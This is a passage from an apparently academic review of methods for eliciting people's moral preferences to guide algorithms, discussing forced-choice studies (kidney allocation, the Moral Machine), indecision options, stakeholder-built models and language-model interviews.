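One of the four people who changed their opinions had said that work hours shouldn't matter, but after seeing them in a comparison began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Such changes are hard to interpret. This one may have been a real discovery, because quality of life is a plausible reason to give someone a kidney. Or the participant may have looked for a way to use work hours because the table had a row for them. If the interviewer had asked directly about quality of life, the participant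 might have ignored work hours.

A developer could test this by adding a feature for quality of life and checking whether work hours still affect the choices. If they no longer do, people were using work hours only as a clue to quality of life. The open discussion makes this test possible, because the choices alone would show only that people gave weight to work hours.

### When the same person answers again

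A list of features is less useful if people would give a different one next week. The two main studies of change over time used features chosen in advance, so they measure whether people make the same choices again but not whether they would list the same features.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study with four features and 52 in a second with five. In the second study, people chose the same patient over 99% of the time on average in easy comparisons, and 86 to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six repeated comparisons.

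Haste doesn't seem to explain this inconsistency. In one controversial comparison, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. They were also less consistent when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar values. The linear choice model predicts this, so people with stable weights can still choose inconsistently in close cases.

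To see whether the weights themselves changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two linear models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible comparisons. As a benchmark, they simulated people who always applied the same rules in the same order. Models fitted to different sessions from the same simulated person agreed on only 89%. Most of the disagreement between sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to so few answers, though real people did vary more than the simulated ones.

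Keswani and colleagues used a similar design in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with eight features and three to five sessions per person. Participants went against their usual answers about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions increased, which suggests that some of the change was gradual rather than random error.

The researchers found that some participants came to use fewer factors. They measured this with entropy, a number that is low when a few features account for most of a person's choices and high when many features matter about equally. If p₁ to p₈ are the shares of importance that a fitted model gives to the eight features, the entropy is:

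H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₈ ln p₈)

Someone who relied equally on all eight features would have an entropy of about 2.08, which would fall to 0.69 if they later relied equally on only two. For other participants, the changes looked more like random variation.

A participant may start using fewer factors for good or bad reasons. After comparing many patients, one person may conclude that work hours and obesity shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. Another may be tired after 60 questions and look only at years of life gained. Both changes would produce the same fall in entropy, but a developer should probably respect the first and discard the second. Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguish legitimate changes from arbitrary ones, and argue that researchers can't tell from choices alone how or why people change.

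Predictions for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable had error rates 5 to 16% higher than predictions for stable people, and these errors grew over time. Retraining the system on their latest answers would help if they had reconsidered, but if they had stopped paying attention, it would train the system on answers that reflect fatigue.

Keswani and colleagues asked the people who finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy, but only at the end. Researchers could combine the methods by adding an open question about what should count, asked before the first session and again after the last. If someone had stopped using obesity and could explain that it often comes from poverty, developers would have a reason to remove it from that person's model. If the person still called obesity important but no longer took it into account when choosing,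 developers would have a reason to distrust the later answers.

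## What forced choice hides

When participants in the studies of moral stability changed their choice of patient between sessions, some may never have preferred either one. They couldn't say so, because every question required them to pick one of the two.

Researchers restrict participants by choosing which features they see and which answers they can give. A team could build its feature list from hundreds of interviews and still offer only "Patient A" and "Patient B" as answers. In the kidney interviews, participants could say that race or gender should not count, but in a forced choice, someone who thinks a feature should not count must still pick a patient. Researchers then fit a model that uses the pick as evidence of how much the feature matters to that person.

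### How 20% becomes 68%

In an invented example, a study shows people a younger and an older pedestrian who are otherwise alike, and asks which of them a car should spare. Twenty percent of participants want the car to spare the younger person. The other 80% want the car to treat both equally, but the study doesn't offer that answer. They have to pick someone, and 60% of them pick the younger person.

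20% + (0.6 × 80%) = 68%

The study reports that 68% of people want to spare the young, but 48 of those 68 percentage points come from people who reject the use of age. A linear choice model fitted to the answers gives being younger a weight of ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. A system that always chose the higher-valued option would spare the younger person every time, against the wishes of four out of five participants.

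Even if the people who reject the use of age picked at random, the study would still record 60% for the younger person. The figure would fall to 50% only if 62.5% of those people picked the older one.

Recruiting more participants would not reveal the problem, because the study would also record 68% if 68% of people wanted to spare the young and 32% wanted to spare the old. Asking each person the same question several times would help only if those who reject the use of age switched between the two pedestrians. Someone who always picks the younger one for lack of a better option gives the same answers as someone who wants cars to use age.

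### Adding an equal-treatment option

Bigman and Gray tested whether this had happened in the Moral Machine experiment. For their main study, they recruited 1,174 people in the US and 1,178 in the UK, using samples designed to resemble each country's population. They asked how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each of the Moral Machine's nine factors except the choice between humans and pets.

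The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two answers, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When participants had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was a third option. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so both groups should have had similar views, and almost everyone who chose women in the two-answer version would probably have preferred equality. In the three-answer version, about 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and equality was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about saving more or fewer people.

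The equality option did not mention killing, so people may have chosen it partly because it sounded nicer. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the main exception, with 53.1% now preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

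In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people it could save. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from this that people want racist cars on the road. They argue that the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status.

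### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They accept that Moral Machine visitors could not say explicitly that age should not count, but point out that visitors could act on that view. Each accident involved at least two moral factors, so someone who thought cars should ignore age could decide by another factor, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions of visitors had done this, age would have ranked last among the nine factors, but it ranked near the top.

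This is a good argument, as the invented example shows. Suppose the 80% who reject the use of age always keep the car on course, and the program puts the younger person in its path half the time. These participants then spare the younger person in half their answers, and the study records 60% for the young and 40% for the old. The 20-point difference equals the share of people who want to spare the young, so the format has not exaggerated the effect of age. However, a system that gave age any weight would still go against the views of the other 80%.

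The results for gender suggest that many people do decide by other features when they can. Moral Machine visitors spared women only about 55% of the time, while 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose women when gender was the only feature they could decide by. The first figure is a share of decisions and the second a share of people, so they are not directly comparable, but people may well have used gender mainly as a tie-breaker.

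Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the equality option. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds attractive, but it would be just as accurate to say that the car should indiscriminately kill both. They note that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less flattering wording. On the gender question, it fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%.

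Their best evidence is previously unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging 13 accident scenarios, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant treating them equally. The site set each slider to a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their choices, and the visitor could correct it. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which provided data from 585,531 people.

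The midpoint was the most common slider position for gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, which fits the weak preferences in the original experiment. It was not the most common for saving humans, saving more lives, saving the young or saving people who cross legally, even when the researchers counted only the sliders that people had moved.

In the forced choices, visitors tended to spare people of higher social status, but on the slider for status they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues say that the forced choices may reveal an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

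The sliders also have a weakness. A visitor who had mostly spared children found the age slider already set towards the baby, and had to drag it to an unlabelled midpoint to express a preference for equality. Some people may have moved it only part of the way, or left it near the start to stay consistent with the choices they had just made.

### What the exchange settled

| Factor | Forced choices on the Moral Machine | Most common slider position | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed |
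|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Save the young | Save the young | Equal (about 80%) |
| Lawfulness | Save the lawful | Save the lawful | Equal in study 1, save the lawful in study 2 |
| Social status | Save higher status | Equal | Equal |
| Fitness | Save the fit (weak) | Equal | Equal |
| Gender | Save women (weak) | Equal | Equal |

Both teams found that people want cars to save more lives, and that when equal treatment is an option, it is the most common answer for status, fitness and gender. A developer who relied on forced-choice results to train a car to use these three features would be misreading the public.

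The exchange did not settle what people think about age. The two teams used different samples and wording, and the Moral Machine visitors had judged 13 accidents before they saw the sliders. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people from one sample to the sliders or the three answers, but neither team did this.

It is also unclear what a car should do if people want equal treatment. Bigman and Paulo argue that "equal" treatment can be understood in different ways and propose asking about impartiality instead. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, it could flip a coin, which gives each side the same chance, or it could ignore age and save the two elderly people. People who choose "treat equally" might mean either, and a developer would have to know which.

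### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people. The patients differed in age, number of child dependents and how much they drank. One group had to choose a patient, and the other could also answer "flip a coin".

The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. Some questions produced a much larger share:

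| Question 10 | Popular patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin not offered | 54 (90%) | 6 (10%) | – |
| Coin offered | 22 (35%) | 5 (8%) | 35 (56%) |

Most people who had the option preferred to leave the decision to chance, but a developer who saw only the first row would conclude that people strongly favour one patient. McElfresh and colleagues report a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. If they have to choose, people overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin.

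Researchers might try to correct for this afterwards by assuming that people flip a coin only when the two patients seem equally deserving. A forced choice would then make them pick at random, and each coin answer would count as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues tested this assumption. The more popular patients won 83% of the votes in the group without a coin. In the group with a coin, they won 77% when coin answers were split in half and 89% when those answers were discarded. The researchers rejected both corrections as statistically inconsistent with the forced votes, though their test appears to treat each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates the evidence.

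We estimate that without a coin, the coin flippers would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time. This assumes that the two groups had similar views and that the coin changed nobody else's answer. The result is close to the invented example about age, in which 60% of the people who wanted equal treatment picked the younger pedestrian.

Forced choice exaggerated or blurred people's preferences, but the same patient won in both groups on all 15 questions. The method would be good enough for a developer who only needed to know which patient to favour, but it would mislead one who wanted to know when to hold a lottery.

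In a larger study, with 132 people in each group and 40 random comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues asked why people choose to flip a coin. They wrote a mathematical model for each of several explanations. A person might flip when the patients are too similar, when both are so deserving that choosing between them is painful, or when neither patient is better in every respect.

No single model predicted best for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the model based on similarity predicted best for 29, and the model based on two deserving patients for 22. A neural network did best for another 30, but it doesn't explain their answers. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person, so they may have misclassified many individuals. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that every coin flip means the patients are tied, because some people may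 not want to be responsible for the decision and might prefer to leave it to a doctor.

### People with several priorities

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) explain indecision by assuming that a person has several priorities that can conflict. For example, someone may want a kidney programme to save as many years of life as possible and also to respect the waiting list. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

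An ordinary linear model subtracts the reasons for patient B from the reasons for patient A and keeps only the difference. Flanigan and Si keep two separate totals:

- support for A = the sum of weight × strength over the priorities that favour A
- support for B = the sum of weight × strength over the priorities that favour B

A person is indifferent if the two totals together fall below a threshold, which means that nothing important is at stake. The person is conflicted if the totals together are large but the gap between them is small compared with their sum. Otherwise, the person prefers the patient with more support. Here are three invented cases, with both thresholds set at 0.25:

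| Case | For A | For B | Gap | Sum | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gains many more years, B has waited much longer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Conflict |
| A gains slightly more years, B has waited slightly longer | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Indifference |
| A gains many more years, B has waited slightly longer | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Prefers A |

The ordinary model can't distinguish the first two cases because the gap is 0.05 in both. Yet someone might be happy with a coin flip between two similar patients but want a committee to discuss the agonising case.

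Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when conflicted or indifferent people have to choose. They gave 40 simulated people random weights on five features. When undecided, these people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority that favoured one option, or chose whoever was most similar to themselves. The learning program incorrectly modelled their choices as ordinary noisy ones.

The program's estimates of the weights were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error, but its decisions lost on average only 0.5 to 2.6% of the value at stake, as measured by the simulated person's true weights. In the worst possible case, the loss was 17 to 39%. The damage was greatest when people favoured those similar to themselves, because this pushes the weights in a consistent direction, unlike coin flips.

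The researchers then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program's total error in the weights fell below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the program assumed. Throwing away the undecided answers gave an even larger error of 0.34. It made almost no difference whether people said why they were undecided.

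An undecided answer rules out many more combinations of weights than an ordinary choice does, because it shows that the two patients' totals are close together or that both are small. An ordinary choice mainly shows which patient has more support.

These results probably overstate the benefit for real studies. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real participants might choose "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The program also chose its own questions, and undecided answers may be less useful when the questions are random. When indecision was most widespread, the forced-choice program did better.

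An "undecided" button also can't capture every priority. Someone may want a kidney programme to avoid turning down one group of patients disproportionately often. Whether the next kidney should go to a member of that group then depends on who received the others, and a comparison between two patients doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can detect the most extreme priorities of this kind. Researchers would have to ask people about the programme as a whole.

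### Compromises and reframed dilemmas

People may also reject both options because they can think of something better. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* presents 307 dilemmas based on film plots and on situations that AI systems might face. It adds two options to each: a compromise that keeps an important aim from each side, and a reframing that, for instance, takes into account someone the original options left out.

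When people had four options, they chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, and the compromise was the most popular choice. They chose the added options at almost the same rate whether a person or GPT-5 had written them.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. People clicking at random would have chosen one of the two additions 50% of the time, and only five people judged each dilemma. The instructions also required the added options to be realistic and to ease the conflict, so it isn't surprising that people liked them. The paper cites stronger evidence from Guzmán and colleagues, who gave 1,745 people dilemmas about war that included intermediate options. In at least one condition, 71% chose a compromise.

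Extra options help a developer only if the system can carry them out. An AI adviser could suggest a compromise between two colleagues, but a kidney programme can't split a kidney between two patients. Participants in the four-option experiment rarely chose the extra options in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security. Someone still has to write these options, so adding them moves some of the researchers' influence from selecting the features to writing the answers.

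### How much the wording matters

If the allowed answers can change the results this much, the wording of the question might too. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) tested this with 747 Americans. Each made ten choices between two people described by eight features, including age, race, children, health and criminal history.

The researchers varied the resource at stake: housing, tuition assistance, a life-saving COVID treatment or ventilator, or a device for mild pain. Some participants decided who should receive the resource, while others decided who should lose it. Only some questions mentioned fairness.

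The wording made a significant difference in only three of eight statistical tests, all involving tuition or pain relief, where the stakes were lower. Two of these results had p = 0.03, which is weak evidence with eight tests. The clearest effect was on tuition, where it mattered whether participants gave the money or took it away.

The resource itself made a larger difference. Participants favoured older people for housing and pain relief but younger people for tuition and life-saving treatment, so a developer can't learn one weight for age and use it for every resource.

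These results suggest that small changes in wording usually do little harm. But every version of the main question required participants to pick one of two people, so we can't tell from this study how the results would change if participants could refuse to choose.

The study by Hannan and colleagues offers some support for the Moral Machine team's reply. Participants largely ignored race when choosing between people and rated it as unimportant afterwards. With seven other features to use, they could apparently keep one they rejected from affecting a forced choice. Hannan and colleagues warn that racial inequality can still enter indirectly, because participants relied heavily on criminal history.

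### When people dislike every option

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, raise a broader objection. They studied San Francisco's system for assigning children to public schools. Families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm gave them their preferred choices where possible. In 2018, the school board voted to replace the system, partly because it had not reduced segregation.

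Some parents couldn't express what they wanted most by ranking schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council asked for high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to get a good education. A family that agreed could only rank the existing schools. The district might have read that ranking as a preference for a distant school, when the family wanted a better one nearby.

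Adding options doesn't remove this problem, which arose in San Francisco even though nobody there had to choose between just two schools. In a study of kidney allocation or self-driving cars, a participant may likewise think that the government should recruit more donors, or that cars should drive slowly enough to avoid most of these dilemmas. An allocation algorithm can't use such an answer, but the people who fund the programme or set speed limits can.

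Robertson and Salehi still think rankings can be a helpful signal, especially when participants have similar power and resources, but they suggest also giving people other ways to take part. For example, families could say how much they value a short journey or a language programme, and help decide which of these factors the system should consider.

### Reasons to force a choice

Forced choices show what people would give up, which separate questions about each feature can't do. Bigman and Gray's survey let people ask for equal treatment of lawful and unlawful pedestrians and also say that cars should save more lives. But if someone wants cars to favor lawful pedestrians and to save more lives, those two answers don't show whether the car should spare one person crossing legally or two crossing illegally. The Moral Machine presented its visitors with such conflicts, which Awad and colleagues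 argue makes it possible to measure priorities against each other.

Forced choice also stops people from avoiding hard questions or giving the answer that sounds best. Hannan and colleagues mention people on dating sites who say they have no racial preference but behave as if they had a strong one. They also cite a validation study in which choices between described profiles came within 2 percentage points of real behaviour.

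This is a good reason to use forced choice to predict what people will do, but a weaker reason to use it to decide what an AI system should do, because people's behaviour reflects biases they may sincerely reject. The Moral Machine visitors who favoured high-status victims and then set the slider to equality were not necessarily being evasive. Hannan and colleagues suggest using choices to study implicit preferences and direct ratings to study the norms people endorse.

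The last argument for forced choice is that some systems must act, but it doesn't follow that participants must name a patient. A kidney programme can't abstain when two patients need the only available kidney, but its software can carry out instructions such as "flip a coin" or "ignore age". It can't carry out "I don't know", though a hospital could send such cases to a committee. There is no time for that when a car's brakes fail, so the car's developers need a rule for every case, even if the rule is to stay on course.

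Researchers can also collect both kinds of answer by offering a coin flip first, then asking those who chose it which person they would pick if they had to. In the invented example about age, the first question would show that 80% reject the use of age, and the second would show that 60% of that group lean towards the younger person. The study would take longer, and some people might name a person straight away to avoid the extra question.

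## Mixed designs and open-ended elicitation with language models

Mixed designs give participants some influence over what a study tells them about the patients they compare, whereas an "equal" or "undecided" button only lets them refuse to rank two patients. Participants might reject features on a list, help to write the list, explain their answers, or propose principles for others to vote on. These designs differ in when a consideration enters the study and who can remove it.

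### Sorting a list that someone else wrote

One simple way to involve participants is to show them the features and ask which ones should count. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, did this for a hypothetical algorithm that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. They asked 90 people on Mechanical Turk about five features: race, gender, age, the seriousness of the charge and the number of prior convictions.

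The researchers took these features from the COMPAS dataset, which contains records of real defendants and their scores from a commercial risk tool. They wanted features that participants could easily understand and that differed in moral relevance. They expected most people to consider race arbitrary, prior convictions highly relevant, and age somewhere in between, so they included some features because they expected people to reject them. That makes sense in a demonstration of sorting, but the participants had no part in choosing the features.

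Participants said how far they agreed that each feature could ethically affect the decision about a defendant. Then, for each of 25 pairs of defendants who differed in at most two attributes, they chose which defendant deserved a more lenient decision. They also learned whether each defendant would in fact reoffend. The researchers fitted a linear choice model to each person's choices and averaged the weights.

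| Feature | When asked directly | Average weight in favour of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Race (non-white) | Irrelevant | 0.11 |
| Gender (male) | Irrelevant on average, opinions mixed | −0.19 |
| Age (under 25) | Relevant on average, opinions mixed | 0.13 |
| Charge (felony) | Relevant | −0.46 |
| Prior convictions | Relevant | −0.25 |

Race and gender affected the choices even though most participants had rejected them, and gender had more weight than age. Averaging may explain part of this. The average weight on race was 0.16 among liberals and 0.01 among conservatives, so some participants may have ignored race while others weighted it heavily.

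The two questions also differ. One participant wanted to be lenient to a non-white defendant because so many people from minorities go to prison. This person could, without contradiction, object to an algorithm that counts race against defendants and still want to compensate for past discrimination. Someone who answers "race is irrelevant" may mean that race must never harm anyone or that it must never make any difference, and a developer would need to know which.

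Forced choice may also have contributed. Yaghini and colleagues left out a neutral answer because they worried that offering one would make people think less carefully and that neutral answers would give the model no information. Simulations by Flanigan and Si suggest that "undecided" answers can be quite informative. When Yaghini and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a neutral answer, they found no significant differences in the weights, but with only 20 participants they could have missed all but large differences.

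The sorting did not remove the rejected features from the researchers' definition of fairness. They call the features that should not affect outcomes a defendant's circumstance, c, and they put a feature there if more than half of participants reject it. They also calculate how much leniency each defendant deserves, d. A decision policy is fair if, for every level of d and any two circumstances c and c′:

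F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

Here F is the distribution of u, the benefit or harm that defendants receive. Equally deserving men and women, for example, should have the same prospects. But the researchers calculate d from all the features, including the rejected ones. A majority can therefore vote that race is irrelevant and end up with a formula in which being non-white makes a defendant slightly more deserving. To make the vote exclude race, a developer would also have to remove race from the calculation of d.

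Participants could not add features, but they could explain their answers in text boxes. One argued that courts should consider cognitive ability instead of age itself. The researchers quote such comments but did not turn them into features. Their instructions gave a defendant's job and dependents as examples of things that might matter, although neither appeared in the comparisons. Some participants said afterwards that they hoped real algorithms used more than six or seven attributes.

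### Stakeholders who train their own models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) involved people in more of the process. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh whose volunteers take surplus food to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the closest one may not be the neediest. The participants were donors, volunteers, the non-profit's staff and people from the recipient organisations.

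They built the algorithm in several steps:

1. The researchers asked stakeholders what should matter and settled on a list of features. It included travel time, the size of the recipient organisation, poverty and access to food in its area, and how recently it had received a donation.
2. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted a model to their choices. Participants also wrote scoring rules of their own.
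3. Participants looked at both models and chose the one that represented their views better.
4. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient one point for every other recipient ranked below it. The recipients with the most points go to the top of a list, and a staff member makes the final decision.

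Participants chose how much weight each group's vote should have, and on average they gave the most to the staff.

The researchers tested the algorithm on records of past donations. It sent more food than the staff had to poorer areas with worse access to food, without making the average trip longer. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs.

Stakeholders could introduce new considerations to this system when the researchers asked them what mattered. After that, participants could drop a feature from their own models by giving it no weight, but not from other people's models. They had more control than the people who sorted defendants' features, because they could inspect a model and reject it before the system used it to vote on their behalf.

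The researchers still turned the suggestions into a usable list, and the available data limited what they could include. If several people had said that a food pantry should treat visitors with respect, the algorithm would have needed a measure of how respectfully each pantry treated them. The non-profit would have had to collect that information or leave the consideration to the staff member who made the final decision.

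### Explanations attached to fixed features

People who can't change the features may still be able to explain their choices. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use such explanations to predict people's later answers.

The researchers object to asking people which of two patients should get an organ, as Freedman and colleagues did. They argue that this confuses means with ends, because people have to choose the mechanism when they should be saying what it ought to achieve. Their own participants compared two versions of the entire heart transplant system. In one question, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose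 either option or answer "too close to call".

These questions let people express some priorities that no comparison between two patients can capture, such as how often a programme helps a particular group. But the researchers chose which outcomes to show, drawing six objectives from earlier work on heart transplants and refining them with clinical experts.

| Objective | Average weight |
|---|---|
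| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of waiting patients who get no transplant | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels (less is better) | 0.04 |

The researchers recruited from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 people who completed the study had doctorates. Another 22 quit after an average of about eight questions. Those who finished each answered about 40 questions while a program learned their weights, then ten random questions to test the result. The linear model predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% when the researchers excluded "too close to call" answers.

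Thirteen participants had written at least one explanation. The researchers gave these participants' earlier answers and explanations to three language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, and asked the models to predict each participant's test answers. The best model was right 73.1% of the time, or 79.2% when it also received the person's fitted weights. The linear model alone scored 82.3%.

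The two highest scores, 82.3% and 79.2%, differ by only four correct predictions (107 and 103) on 130 test questions answered by 13 people. The study also doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because every version of the language model received them. Participants counted as having supplied explanations even if they had explained just one answer out of 40, so the models may have received few explanations.

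The researchers conclude that the results support using the linear model to predict choices in this setting. That seems reasonable for choices between options described by these six objectives, but the test could not have detected a missing objective. If a participant had written that children should come first, even a perfect reading of that explanation would not have improved the predictions, because the options did not include the number of children who received hearts. Participants could raise a new consideration only in their explanations, which the researchers used only to predict answers. To find a seventh objective, the researchers would have had to look in the explanations for considerations the options left out, add one to the descriptions and ask people to compare again.

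Zilberstein and colleagues then used the averaged weights to design an allocation policy. In a simulation based on 2019 data, it achieved 95% of the value that an algorithm with perfect knowledge of the future could have, compared with 66% for the current US policy. These percentages measure value by the same six objectives, so a policy could score well while neglecting something else that participants cared about.

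Features of individual patients also return at this stage, because the policy uses 120 characteristics of the patient and donor to estimate how many years the patient would gain. These probably include age, which helps to predict survival. A participant might want more years of life per heart but object to putting a 70-year-old behind a 30-year-old. This person could not raise that objection when answering the questions about the whole system.

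### A language model that asks the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict their judgments. Besides tasks about online articles and email addresses, the study included a moral one about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

The researchers divided the 121 participants in the moral task into four groups:

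- 30 people wrote a short explanation of their view, without an interview.
- 30 people judged situations that GPT-4 invented.
- 30 people answered yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 wrote.
- 31 people answered open-ended questions that GPT-4 wrote.

For each new question, the researchers gave GPT-4 the conversation so far and instructed it to ask about something new. Afterwards, all participants judged a set of situations that the researchers had written. GPT-4 used what each person had said to estimate the probability that they would approve of the theft in each situation.

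The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 estimated an 80% chance of approval, the prediction scored 0.8 when the person approved and 0.2 when they did not. The researchers measured how much this score improved over a prediction made without any information about the person. They also tracked the improvement minute by minute, to give credit to methods that learned quickly.

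In the moral task, all three kinds of interview led to significantly better predictions than no information, but none was significantly better than asking people to write down their view. The yes-or-no questions did better than the written answers in every task, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the moral task had too few participants to establish a difference there. This result therefore gives developers little guidance on whether to interview people or ask for a written answer.

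The interviews may still help people who don't realise what they have left out. In the moral task, participants first gave an average rating of 5.4 out of 7 for how well they had covered their views. After they had seen the test situations, the average fell to 4.8. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people who write an explanation overestimate how complete it is.

This early work used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models might ask more useful questions. The heart transplant study used much newer models, but only to predict answers, so it doesn't show whether they are better at interviewing people.

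Developers also can't easily replace the participants with simulated ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions as someone with a particular moral outlook, such as a Kantian, a utilitarian or an ethical egoist. Methods that worked better on simulated people generally worked better on real ones too in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the moral task. Someone who says they are a utilitarian may still have views about theft that don't follow from the theory.

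### Does the model bring its own list?

The kidney interviewers prepared a list of nine features, which anyone can check for omissions. GPT-4 had no such list, but many of the questions it generated mentioned specific considerations, such as starving children, closed shops and large corporations. Even one open-ended question, about the effect of circumstances, gave "extreme hunger or poverty" as examples. A participant given this question will probably discuss need, even if something else would have come to mind first.

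The researchers also contributed considerations. When they instructed GPT-4 to invent situations, they gave it an example in which someone is starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste. GPT-4 may have taken need and waste from this example, or it might have generated them without it.

Participants could still bring up considerations that GPT-4's questions left out. When GPT-4 asked one person about stealing from a large corporation to feed their family, the person said that this would probably be fine, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would not. The question had not mentioned revenge, and a yes-or-no answer would not have shown that this motive mattered to the participant. But GPT-4 chose the topic of every question, and the instructions asked participants not to ask any of their own because the chatbot couldn't answer them.

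Li and colleagues asked participants how much the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered. Average ratings were higher in the moral and email tasks than in the article task, which suggests that some considerations came from the model. This could be a benefit, since people often approve of a feature they forgot to mention, but it also means the model had some influence over the list of features.

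To check whether the interviews had changed people's judgments, the researchers compared how often interviewed participants and those who had only written an explanation gave approving answers in each test situation. They found no shift, but the check could detect only fairly large effects. With about 90 people in one group and 30 in the other, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points on a single situation.

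The interviews could change people's reasons even if their verdicts stayed the same. Suppose everyone approves of stealing bread for a starving child. People who wrote freely might say that parents have a duty to feed their children, while people GPT-4 had asked about corporations might say that the shop can afford the loss. A developer would derive different features from the two explanations, and those features would give different answers if the shop were poor.

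A model can also omit morally relevant details, as some seemed to do when Kilov and colleagues hid such details in longer stories. A participant interviewed by a model can correct a misleading question, but is less likely to notice that the model never asked about something relevant.

Researchers could measure the model's influence more directly by asking people to write down what matters before the interview, then recording whether the person or the model first mentioned each consideration. They could also have several models interview similar groups. If one model kept leading people to talk about property rights and another to talk about need, the lists would reflect the choice of model as well as the participants' views. At the end of the interview, participants could remove anything they had discussed only because the model had asked.

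### Statements that participants write

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write statements about how an AI system should behave and vote on each other's statements. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wanted to use the results as a constitution, which is a list of principles that a language model uses during training to judge its own responses.

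The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults who broadly resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and can submit statements for others to vote on. Participants could therefore raise new considerations at any time while voting was open.

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to start the process, which also showed participants what sort of statement to write. Participants then added more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. That averages a few dozen votes each, so most participants voted on only a small part of the collection.

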